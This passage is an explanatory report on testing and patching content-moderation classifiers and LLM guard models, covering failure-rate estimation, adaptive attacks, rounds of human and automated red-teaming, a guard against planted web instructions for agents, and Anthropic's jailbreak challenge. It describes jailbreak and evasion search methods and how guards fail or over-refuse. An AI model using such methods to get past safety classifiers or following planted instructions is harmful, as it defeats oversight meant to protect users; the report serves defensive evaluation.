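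The method relies on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. If late training introduced a new kind of weakness, the predictor would rate the positions that expose it as safe, and the search would avoid them. The team also tried rerunning the positions that had caused falls during training. For one of the five humanoid agents, this found no failures, although the agent still fell from other positions. A platform that retests a classifier only on its old mistakes could likewise miss other mistakes.

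A guided search can also produce an estimate of the overall failure rate, as long as the tester knows how much more often the search picks risky cases. Suppose a classifier has passed a million posts and a predictor selects the 10,000 most suspicious. Reviewers read 1,000 random posts from the suspicious group and find 50 harmful ones, so the group contains about 500. They read another 1,000 from the remaining 990,000 and find none. If they had instead read 2,000 random posts from the whole million, they would have found about one of those 500. But by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the remaining posts, or 2,970, could still be harmful, so most of the possible failures are among the posts the predictor did not select.

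For the humanoid, this kind of weighting reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate the true failure rate within a factor of three, 95% of the time, from 510,000 to 15,000. The team acknowledges that if the predictor underrates some kinds of failure, an estimate from a limited sample will often be too low. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if those tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

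### Forecasting from a small sample

The same weighting works for chatbots, whose answers to a given request vary. Angell and colleagues altered copies of chatbots to give harmful answers more often, sampled from the copies, and weighted the answers to correct for the change. Suppose the copy gives harmful answers 10% of the time and the original gives each of those answers a thousand times less often. In 500 samples, the copy produces about 50 harmful answers, and each counts as one thousandth of an answer. The estimate is 0.05 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000, a rate that would normally take tens of thousands of samples to measure. In their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

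The estimate applies to one exact request, though. Innocent rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict what would happen over many different requests. For each request in a small test, they measured the probability p of a bad answer. They then looked only at the ten riskiest requests and fitted a straight line relating

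log(1 ÷ n) to −log(−log p)

where p is now the level that only one request in n reaches. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of p by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 gives a bad answer once in 10^6 tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the next exponents are 2.67 and 1.78. The riskiest request in 10,000 would give a bad answer once in about 460 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 once in about 60.

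The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the sampled requests instead of only the riskiest. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they give people false reassurance.

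A platform could try something similar with a classifier's scores on harmful posts, using a small sample to estimate how low the lowest score in a million posts is likely to be. This might work for misses that come from the ordinary spread of scores, but probably not for a blind spot, because a small sample is unlikely to contain any post with the pattern that causes it, and the lowest-scoring posts in the sample score low for other reasons.

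Jones and colleagues also assume that future requests will resemble past ones and that only their number will grow. They note that real adversaries adjust to what works, so a forecast based on old posts would not predict what happens once knowledge of a blind spot spreads.

### Why a failed search gives no such limit

The rule of three assumes a random sample, so it can't show that a classifier's failure rate is below 0.03% when an adversary sends it 10,000 rewrites and none evades it. These rewrites aren't a random sample, because each one depends on the results of the ones before. If the search tried 1,000 synonym swaps on each of ten seed posts, it has mostly tested one idea on ten posts.

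Failed searches can still limit how often the same search would succeed. If someone picks 300 harmful posts at random, runs the complete search on each and fails every time, they can be about 95% confident that the search would succeed on fewer than 1% of such posts. A different search could still succeed more often, as the ring attack on the patched KataGo showed.

Software testers face the same difficulty in fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares fuzzing to counting insect species in a rain forest. Ecologists use the number of species that appeared only once or twice in a sample to estimate how many it missed. If many species appeared only once, many more probably did not appear at all.

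A simple version of this, the Good–Turing estimate, says that the chance that the next find belongs to a new type is about

f₁ ÷ n

where n is the number of finds and f₁ is the number of types that have turned up exactly once. Another formula from ecology estimates the number of types still missing as at least

f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

where f₂ is the number of types that have turned up exactly twice. Suppose a search finds 1,000 posts that fool a classifier, and people sort them into 12 types, of which four contain one post and two contain two. The chance that the next find is of a new type is about 0.4%, and at least four types remain undiscovered. An attack success rate would be the same if all 1,000 posts belonged to a single type.

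Böhme tested estimates of this kind by running a popular fuzzer on six programs for a total of about eight months of computing time. This fuzzer also chooses new inputs based on earlier ones, which violates the assumptions behind the formulas, but the estimates still became more accurate as testing went on.

These estimates would be harder to apply to blind spots, because somebody has to decide which failures belong to the same type. In the photograph experiment described earlier, three people who saw the same set gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time. The estimates also cover only types that the search can reach. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimated risk as the risk from an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a tool no more efficient than the tester's. Even that may be too optimistic when a search learns as it goes. The ring adversary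 showed no consistent strategy early in its training, so its early wins would have been a poor guide to what it found later.

### The cost of finding a failure

Another measure is how much work it takes to find one failure. Exploitability doesn't measure this, but it matters a lot to a platform whether an adversary needs ten queries or a million.

A classifier that looks weaker by success rate can look stronger by the number of queries needed for each changed verdict. In the BODEGA tests, BERT-ATTACK changed the verdict more often on news articles than on propaganda sentences, but it needed about 1,010 queries per changed verdict on articles and about 106 on sentences (average queries per text divided by success rate). If half of the altered texts no longer deserved their original label, both figures would double. The query count should also include any queries an adversary uses for training.

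The number of tests needed to find a failure depends on the search, however. Uesato and colleagues varied the number of starting positions their predictor considered before each test. With 1,000 positions, finding a fall took a median of 173 episodes. With 10,000 it took 33, and with 100,000 it took 11. The humanoid was equally likely to fall in all three cases. The measured number is therefore an upper limit on how many tests are needed, and it drops whenever someone improves the search. It is best used to compare two versions of a model under the same search, and only if the search was not designed for one of them.

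### Testing a defence with attacks designed for it

That last condition is hard to meet after a patch, because the patch was usually a response to the existing search. Security researchers therefore require an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. If the defenders then change anything, the attack has to take the change into account.

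Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that older attacks are not good enough because their designers tuned them against older defences. These attacks can fail for reasons that have little to do with how robust a new model is. For example, some defences distort the gradients that a white-box search follows. The search stalls, but an adversary who looks only at the model's outputs can still find inputs that fool it.

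Carlini and colleagues also give a reason for using an adversary even when nobody is likely to attack. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion times, so they can hardly distinguish it from one that never fails. If a strong adversary tries hard to cause a failure and can't, that is better evidence. But the evidence is only as good as the attempt, and the people who built a defence are badly placed to attack it. The paper advises them to drop the defender's role completely and try as hard as they can to break their own work.

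An evaluation also needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the adversary wants, knows and can do. For a content classifier, the adversary might see scores, be able to send up to 50 queries per post and have to keep each post harmful. An attack that used 5,000 queries would be worth knowing about, but it wouldn't disprove a claim about attacks limited to 50. Evaluators should assume the adversary knows how the defence works, because a method is hard to keep secret.

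The measured failure rate also depends on how results from different attacks are combined. Suppose three attacks each fool a classifier on 20% of posts, and no post is affected by more than one attack. Reporting only the most successful attack gives a failure rate of 20%, but an adversary who can try all three succeeds on 60%. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends counting an input as a failure if any attack succeeds on it.

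Defenders often overestimate how thoroughly they have tested their defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences by reading each paper for possible weak points and then building attacks aimed at them. It concludes that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive evaluation, not that the underlying techniques are worthless.

### Perspective and the problem of repeating a test

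All of these measurements describe a model at one moment. If the owner changes the model without saying so, nobody can tell whether a later search failed because the model improved or because the search was worse.

RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of test sentences, came with scores from the toxicity classifier Perspective that dated from 2020 or earlier. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, scored the same text again in February 2023. The number of prompts that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, while only 232 went from non-toxic to toxic. An adversary who reported that 10,000 harmful prompts got past Perspective in 2023 might have found a blind spot, or might have been using out-of-date labels.

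The team also rescored a public ranking of 37 language models by how often they wrote toxic text. The ranking was only about six months old, but 24 positions changed, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. In the repeat of the HateBench study described earlier, however, Perspective's score on the original GPT-4 samples barely changed.

Soon nobody will be able to check, because Perspective is shutting down. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, will keep the service active until December 31, 2026, and will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 18 were critiques, 83 tested it as a classifier, and 140 used it as a measuring instrument, for example to grade language models.

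To preserve some of the record, the team has published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to check an old score or compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same text, but they can't repeat an adversarial search with it, because a search generates new text and needs a score for each attempt. After December, nobody will be able to rerun Lal and colleagues' search for new types of harm, or check whether the failures that AdaTest's users collected were still there at the end.

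Switching to another company's service could bring back the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI's moderation service offers a name for its latest model, and the model behind that name may change. They recommend models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. Researchers using guard models that read their policy from a prompt also need to record the prompt. For services that don't identify their versions, Pozzobon and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed set of texts and scoring it again before each new comparison. If those scores have changed, researchers need to redo the old results.

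Researchers could more easily measure what a search had missed in Go programs. KataGo's old networks stay public, so Tseng and colleagues could run the same adversary against versions from before and after a patch.

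## How are moderation models patched, and do the patches hold?

A patch for a moderation model can range from a single extra rule to months of repeated attack and retraining. Most patches make the model flag more posts, including some harmless ones. As with KataGo, the best way to test a patch is to run a new search against the patched model.

### An added rule

The quickest patch is a rule that flags every post fitting some description, whatever the classifier's score. Such a rule also flags any harmless posts that fit the description. In the earlier example, the classifier always misses a pattern found in 20 of 20,000 harmful posts. If one post in a thousand is harmful, the platform has about 20 million posts. A rule that caught all 20 and matched only one harmless post in 10,000 would be very selective, but it would still flag about 2,000 harmless posts, or 100 for each harmful post it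 caught.

Rules about particular words are easy to write but usually much less precise. Twitch's AutoMod, which appeared to rely on such words, blocked many harmless messages.

If the model reads its policy as text, a rule can be added as a sentence in that policy. Added rules can have side effects. One model missed subtle hate speech when given Melis and colleagues' longer definition, and the Go program KataGo lost standoffs once it could not pass.

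### A stricter threshold

Moving the threshold needs no new training data. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested how strict a threshold can be. They used a language model to write the next sentence of a story and a classifier to reject any sentence in which a character gets hurt. They set the threshold at about 0.002, so a sentence passed only if the classifier's estimated chance of an injury was below about one in 500.

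On 100,033 random examples, the classifier then missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries. It also rejected 25.5% of the harmless sentences. This hardly mattered for the stories, because the language model could write another sentence. The filter rejected 50% to 60% of the attempts, but when people compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered ones 49.3% of the time, practically a tie.

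A company that filters a chatbot's answers could do the same with some extra computing, but a social network can't ask its users for another post. If one post in a thousand is harmful, a false alarm rate of 25.5% means that about 255 harmless posts are flagged for every harmful one.

### Retraining on known failures

The standard repair is to retrain the classifier on the inputs that the search found. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared retraining with two alternatives. They built toxicity classifiers from BERT and RoBERTa, two similar language models. They trained one version of each on Jigsaw, a collection of human-written comments, and another on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements. They then used a white-box attack to swap words in test texts and kept the altered texts that fooled each classifier.

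The remedy that took the least computation was to switch off two of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The team chose the two whose removal most reduced the model's errors on the altered texts. The second remedy, a form of adversarial training, shifted the numbers that represent each training text in the direction that most increased the model's error, then trained the model on the result. The third retrained the model on a mixture of three parts ordinary text to one part altered text.

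Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on altered texts, then the change in accuracy on ordinary texts in percentage points. Accuracy on altered texts was close to zero before any remedy.

| Classifier | Two heads switched off | Adversarial training | Retraining on altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66%, −0.2 | 43%, +0.1 | 66%, −6.1 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 73%, −0.6 | 69%, +0.4 | 59%, −10.9 |
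| BERT, ToxiGen | 29%, −1.0 | 35%, +0.8 | 45%, +0.5 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 30%, −0.7 | 39%, +0.7 | 59%, +0.2 |

Retraining on altered texts worked best on ToxiGen, where it did not reduce accuracy. On Jigsaw it reduced accuracy substantially, and the retrained RoBERTa classified 83.6% of comments correctly. Because only 7.9% of the Jigsaw comments are toxic, missed toxic comments can explain less than half of its errors, so the model must have flagged at least 9% of the harmless comments.

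Switching off two heads lowers accuracy only slightly, partly because so few of the comments are toxic. The team repeated the test with different proportions of toxic comments. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, the loss of accuracy grew from 1.7 points when 10% of the comments were toxic to 36.9 points when 90% were. These figures imply that the patched model caught about 41 fewer of every 100 toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 3 fewer of every 100 harmless ones.

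The patched model still did well on the altered texts because most of them were harmless. The test set had 583 toxic comments, and the attack on RoBERTa produced 2,415 altered texts, so at least three-quarters of these were harmless comments that the model now flagged. A model that flags less will get more of the altered texts right, and the patch had much the same effect as raising the threshold for flagging a comment.

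The results for adversarial training on Jigsaw are also fragile. RoBERTa reached 69% after its first pass through the training data and fell to 12% after the second. The table shows the best of ten passes.

The team tested every remedy on texts that had fooled the original classifiers and did not report attacking the patched ones. The figures therefore show how well each remedy repaired known failures, but not how easily an adversary could find new ones.

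### Rounds of attack by people

Retraining once is seldom enough, so some teams repeat the cycle. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, took the idea from contests in secure programming. They trained BERT on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to detect offensive language, then asked crowd workers to write offensive messages that the classifier would label safe. After collecting 1,000 such messages, they retrained the classifier and asked workers to fool both the new version and the original.

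In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) collected about 10,000 entries in each of four rounds, using 20 trained annotators and a RoBERTa classifier. The annotators wrote harmless entries as well as hateful ones. From the second round on, half of the entries were copies of other entries with small edits that reversed the correct label, for example by turning an attack on a minority into a complaint about the local council.

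The table shows how often the attackers' texts fooled the newest model in each round.

| Round | Dinan and colleagues: offensive messages passed | Vidgen and colleagues: all errors | Hateful entries passed | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 31% | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 18% | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | different task | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

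(The text of the second paper swaps the last two columns, but only this order fits the number of entries in the first round.)

In the first study, the workers had to change their methods as the classifier improved. When the team asked people for offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 18% of the messages contained profanity. In the third round only 1% did, and workers relied more on negation. A classifier trained on 3,000 of the ordinary offensive messages had an F1 score of 0.14 on messages from the third round, compared with 0.60 for the classifier trained on the attackers' messages.

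For the fourth round, the workers had to continue a conversation instead of writing a single message. Their average score, which had fallen from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third, rose to 2.89. The classifier received only the new message, and a message can be harmless alone but cruel as a reply, so training on more single messages would not have closed this gap. When the team trained a model that also received the earlier conversation, its F1 score on these replies was 0.66, compared with 0.59 without the conversation.

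The first three rounds also made the classifier worse on ordinary Wikipedia comments. Its recall rose from 82% to 86%, but its precision fell from 85% to 71%. For every 100 toxic comments, it caught about 5 more, but its false alarms rose from 14 to 35.

In the second study, part of the drop after round one comes from a change in the task, because the annotators wrote the small edits without seeing how the model classified them. The error rate stopped falling after round three. Vidgen and colleagues argue that the model was still improving, but that the error rate didn't show it because the annotators were getting better at writing difficult entries. That is probably true, but the model was improving slowly by then. On entries from the fourth round, the last model had an F1 score of 0.76 and the one before it 0.75.

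The first retraining is an example of a patch that doesn't generalize. It raised the F1 score on first-round entries from 0.45 to 0.90, but the retrained model did no better than the original on entries that annotators wrote in later rounds. It scored 0.63 against the original's 0.66 in the third round, and both scored 0.61 in the fourth. Retraining also taught the model features specific to the annotators in its training data. In the second round, its performance dropped substantially when the team tested it on entries by other annotators.

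Progress also varied by type of hate speech. Annotators fooled the model with about 18% of their threats in each of the last three rounds. For entries that expressed hostility indirectly, the rate was 40% in the second round, 54% in the third and 45% in the fourth.

False alarms rose at first, then fell. On HateCheck, the test collection described earlier, the model wrongly flagged 33% of harmless posts after the first retraining and 7% after the third. The small edits probably helped, because they gave the model pairs of similar texts with opposite labels. Overall accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%. The test was not fully independent, though, because annotators in the second round worked from a list of known weaknesses that overlaps with HateCheck's categories.

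### How long it takes to find the next failure

Ziegler and colleagues also attacked and retrained their injury classifier. In the first round, contractors wrote stories with injuries that it missed. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those stories. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlights the words that most influence the classifier's score and suggests replacements, sorted by how much they lower it. This is close to an automated word-swapping search, except that a person makes each edit and checks that the injury is still there.

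The check was necessary but not enough. Other people labelled everything the contractors submitted and found an injury in only 46% of the handwritten examples and 62% of those made with the tool. Most of the rest went into training as harmless examples.

The team then had contractors attack the retrained classifier and measured how long each new failure took to find.

| Attackers | Original classifier | After three rounds |
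|---|---|---|
| Contractors without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Contractors with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining therefore doubled the time needed to find a failure, but the tool offset most of that gain. Contractors who used it against the final classifier took 26 minutes per failure, only slightly longer than contractors without it had taken against the original. At that rate, one person could find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

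These times also depend on who is attacking. The failures the contractors found later were milder and often only implied an injury. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found failures that described injuries directly, partly because they had their own ideas about where to look.

Random testing would not have revealed the improvement. On the 100,033 random examples, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 injuries. The strict threshold already caused many false alarms, but retraining did not increase their rate, which was 25.5% for the original classifier and 24.5% for the final one.

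The inputs that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of the remaining failures had been there from the start. In the earlier experiments with AdaTest, however, retraining often created new failures.

### Automated attack and retraining

People are slow and expensive attackers, so newer systems use a language model as the attacker instead. In *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this approach to attack a chatbot that answers questions about images. The chatbot has to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest, which is similar to the decision a content classifier makes.

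The attacker and the chatbot start from the same model and take turns training. The attacker writes requests and earns a reward when a separate guard model judges the chatbot's answer unsafe. The program keeps the requests that succeed in at least half of repeated tries and mixes them with an equal number of harmless ones. The chatbot then trains on this mixture and earns a reward each time it correctly chooses whether to answer or refuse.

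On one benchmark, harmful requests succeeded 67% of the time against the original chatbot and 3% of the time after three rounds. The chatbot refused 0.8% of the questions in a general knowledge test. Ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples reduced the success rate of harmful requests to 14%, but the resulting chatbot refused 20.6% of the general knowledge questions.

An attacker rewarded only for success may find one trick and repeat it, and the chatbot then learns to refuse that trick and little else. The team therefore measured how much the attacker's requests differed and stopped its training when this diversity fell by 10%. Without this check, the attacker still earned high rewards, but harmful requests succeeded against the finished chatbot 37% of the time instead of 3%. That chatbot also refused 10.3% of the general questions, perhaps because a narrow set of attacks had taught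 it a crude rule.

A second check stopped the chatbot's training when it refused too many harmless requests. Without this check, the chatbot refused 13.3% of the general questions and was no safer.

SecTOW's final chatbot was tested only on fixed benchmarks. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) went further with a guard model that checks web pages for planted instructions meant to make an AI agent act against its user's wishes. The guard was first trained on about 177,000 labelled examples. A language model then attacked it, using a record of which attempts had worked and the guard's explanations of its verdicts.

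A validator checked that each attack was realistic and still malicious. The guard trained only on valid attacks that had fooled it. Like the judge in the searches described earlier, the validator keeps mislabelled examples out of the attacker's results, and here it also keeps them out of the training data.

The team tested the finished guard by running the attacker on websites that neither had been trained on. The attacker almost never succeeded with five attempts per example, the limit used in training, but it succeeded on 3.1% to 5.6% of examples with ten attempts. A different attack system, which works on tasks such as summarizing documents and answering questions, succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD, compared with 46% to 92% against three other defences.

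WARD wrongly flagged about 0.25% of the pages that agents visited in ordinary tasks and reduced the agents' performance by less than 0.4%. Two earlier guards wrongly flagged 7% and 13% of the pages and reduced performance by 6% and 8%.

This is the best combination of results among these patches, but ten attempts is a very short search compared with the one that beat KataGo.

### Training for equal verdicts

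The patches above all start from known failures. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, instead train a guard model to give paraphrases the same verdict, which they found guard models often fail to do. One model gave a polite refusal a safety score of 0.98 and a differently worded refusal 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

Their method needs no human labels. A language model rewrites a chatbot's answer in several ways and then discards the versions whose meaning has changed. The guard model scores the rest, the program picks a common target t, and training reduces

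(1 ÷ n) × Σ |pᵢ − t|

where n is the number of versions and pᵢ is the safety score of version i. The loss is zero when every version has the target score.

When Pinneri and Louizos used the average score as the target, the guards drifted towards calling everything safe, and their accuracy fell. Suppose five versions of an answer get safety scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. The average is 0.39, so training towards it would raise the three low scores. Pinneri and Louizos's own method checks whether the scores have a long tail on one side. Here the tail is on the high, safe side, so the method uses the 25th percentile, 0.15, as the target. If the tail is on the unsafe side, it uses the 75th percentile.

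They tested six guard models and recorded how often at least one rewording changed the verdict, averaged over answers that the guard had first scored as safe, unsafe or doubtful. Before training, this figure ranged from 28% to 51%, depending on the model. After training, it ranged from 7% to 25%. Accuracy on a separate benchmark improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points. (The paper's 2.5% is the relative increase.)

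Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. The larger version of ShieldGemma changed its verdict about half as often after training, but its accuracy on the benchmark rose only from 48% to 49%. The training also can't fix a blind spot that covers every wording. If a guard gives all five versions of a threat a safety score of 0.97, the target is 0.97 and the loss is zero, so the guard learns nothing.

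False alarms increased with styles that were not in the guards' training data, such as legal language and imitation Shakespeare. Among answers that a guard had confidently scored as safe, the share whose verdict flipped when the style changed rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger Llama Guard 3 and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian. Some of those answers may have been unsafe, but most of the new flips are probably false alarms.

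Pinneri and Louizos studied natural variation in wording, not deliberate attacks, so their results don't show how the guards would do against an adversary who keeps rewording a text until one version gets through.

### Fresh attacks on patched models

The table shows which patched models were tested against a new attack. The false alarm figures were measured on different kinds of text, so they only roughly indicate how many false alarms each patch adds.

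| Patch | False alarms after the patch | Fresh attack | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on altered texts, Furniturewala and Zubiaga | at least 9% of harmless comments in the worst case | none reported | unknown |
| Three rounds, Dinan and colleagues | 35 per 100 toxic comments, up from 14 | crowd workers | 18% of messages in round three, more in conversations |
| Four rounds, Vidgen and colleagues | 7% of harmless HateCheck posts | trained annotators | 32% of hateful entries |
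| Three rounds and a strict threshold, Ziegler and colleagues | 24.5% of harmless sentences | contractors with a tool | one failure per 26 minutes |
| SecTOW | 0.8% of general questions refused | none reported | unknown |
| WARD | 0.25% of pages | language model, ten attempts | 3.1% to 5.6% of examples |
| Training for equal verdicts | more flipped verdicts in unfamiliar styles | none reported | unknown |

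Every model that faced a fresh attack still failed sometimes, though most of those attacks were not fully adaptive. The contractors and annotators could see a verdict or a score, but none of them designed a new search method around the patch.

A patched moderation model can block most variations of an old attack and still be vulnerable to a new search. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) retrained a guard model, and evasion fell from 75% to about 1% on held-out variants of the attack. A fresh search still beat the retrained guard on 47 of 50 items.

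## What happens when deployed classifiers are searched?

Companies and government testers have searched the classifiers that protect real products, and some have published their results. Most of these results come from tests in which invited people attack a copy of the system under conditions that ordinary users don't have. Accounts of failures in live use are rarer. In the best-documented one, from June 2026, researchers got past a classifier, and a company ended up withdrawing its newest AI model for almost three weeks.

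### OpenAI's moderation model

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the model behind OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text in eight categories, including harassment and self-harm. Harmful text was rare in a sample of the prompts that users sent to OpenAI, with 0.04% involving self-harm and 0.017% containing hateful threats.

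The team therefore used active learning. The latest version of the model scored a large random sample of real traffic, and three procedures selected texts for people to label. The first selected texts at random, the second from those that scored above a threshold, and the third took those that scored closest to 0.5.

To compare active learning with purely random labelling, the team started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the model scored 500,000 texts and people labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Active learning found 67 hateful threats per 10,000 labels, compared with 3 for random labelling.

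Only the random procedure can turn up a confident miss, though, because the other two rely on the model's own scores.

In one of its two other methods for finding surprises, the team used a program that deleted pieces of a training text until the model's score fell below 0.8. This showed what the verdict depended on, and cut the texts from 722 characters to 16 on average. About 97% of the fragments that mattered were really unsafe. The others showed that the model sometimes relied on punctuation or had memorized training examples. The model also flagged the bare phrase "all immigrants.", probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were harmful.

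The second was to have staff try to fool each new model before release. Staff found that a "#" raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. They also found that the model reacted to words such as "black" even in a sentence about hating black cats.

To patch these false alarms, the team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people or an object. They measured the result with a score that summarizes precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the score from 0.417 to 0.551 for hateful content but lowered it from 0.165 to 0.093 for extremely graphic violence. Adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic then raised the scores to 0.843 and 0.443, so real traffic helped much more than the patch. The team did not report attacking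 the patched model again, and the 2024 audit described earlier still found false alarms in OpenAI's service.

### Meta's live tuning system

Meta has used reinforcement learning to improve its hate speech classifiers rather than attack them. Meta AI's *Training AI to detect hate speech in the real world* (2020) describes the Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer, which Meta deployed on Facebook and Instagram in late 2020.

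Engineers usually train a classifier on a fixed dataset to make accurate predictions, and a separate system decides whether to delete a post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. More accurate predictions may not protect users any better. Meta gives the example of a classifier that catches hate speech very few people would have seen but misses hateful posts that spread widely. Meta's new system learns from current posts, and its reward comes from live measurements of how well the platform kept people from seeing hate speech.

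The part that Meta had deployed estimates how useful each training example would be and chooses the data accordingly. Meta was still working on the parts that would search over model designs and simulate enforcement. It gave no before-and-after figures and said its next enforcement report would help assess the effect.

A reward based on what people see will probably do little about a blind spot that few people know of. If 20 posts follow a pattern and get 50 views each, they total 1,000 views, and one missed post that goes viral can get many times that. Once the pattern spreads, the system could respond faster than a classifier with fixed training data, provided that someone labels enough of the missed posts for them to show up in the measurements.

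### Classifiers trained from written rules

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a chatbot answers something it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a field, such as chemical weapons. It is the chatbot equivalent of a blind spot, because the same approach keeps working on new requests.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes guard models that Anthropic built to protect its chatbot, Claude, from universal jailbreaks. Their training data is based on a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed (such as recipes for mustard) and what is not (such as recipes for mustard gas). Claude uses the list to write many questions and answers of both kinds. Anthropic then varies them, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier learns to check the questions and another the answers. Both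 also train on harmless questions written by a contractor, to limit false alarms.

OpenAI's method needed examples from real traffic, whereas Anthropic's can cover harmful requests that nobody has sent yet. If testers discover a new kind of attack, Anthropic can change the constitution and generate new training data. The training data still covers only what Claude or the people who write the rules think of.

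Anthropic tested the classifiers automatically on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. With the classifiers, Claude also refused 0.38 percentage points more of a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, a difference of about 19 conversations, which is too small to rule out chance. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more compute.

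The 10,000 attempts included attacks designed to get past classifiers, but Anthropic had generated them beforehand, so this was not an adaptive attack.

Anthropic had already had people try to jailbreak an earlier prototype, offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so this result does not apply directly to the cheaper version that scored 4.4%.

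### Five days of resistance

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the improved system for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages.

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The other two had used different approaches for different questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

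The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, but a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could update a live system as soon as someone found a weakness.

The grader was a version of Claude that compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and it made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if the grader had worked properly. Participants mostly got around these errors by submitting again, and Anthropic regraded the two people who had stopped one question short.

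### Reading the question with the answer

The first system checked questions and answers separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers exploited this, because an answer can look harmless without the question. For example, "Use twice as much as last time" could be about flour or poison. Anthropic therefore replaced the two checks with a single classifier that reads the question together with the answer as the chatbot writes it.

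This classifier was more robust but took about 50% more compute to run, so the team added a smaller classifier to screen everything first. The larger one checks only what the smaller one flags, about 10% of the traffic. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation and the large one uses 3, checking 100 conversations takes 300 units with the large one alone and 100 + 30 = 130 with both. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm only sends the conversation to the larger classifier.

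The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the chatbot's internal activations, the numbers that it computes anyway while writing. For each token (a word or part of a word), the probe calculates

z = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations and w and b come from training. A higher z means that the text looks more harmful, and a standard formula converts it to a probability. During training, the probe averages z over several tokens in a row, so that one odd word can't condemn a whole answer. If four tokens have z values of −3, −3, 5 and −3, the third alone would mean a probability of harm above 99%, but the average of −1 means 27%.

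The second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier because each catches things the other misses. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds about 1% to the cost of running the chatbot Claude Opus 4.

The team compared the versions by counting high-risk failures, which are attacks that get answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

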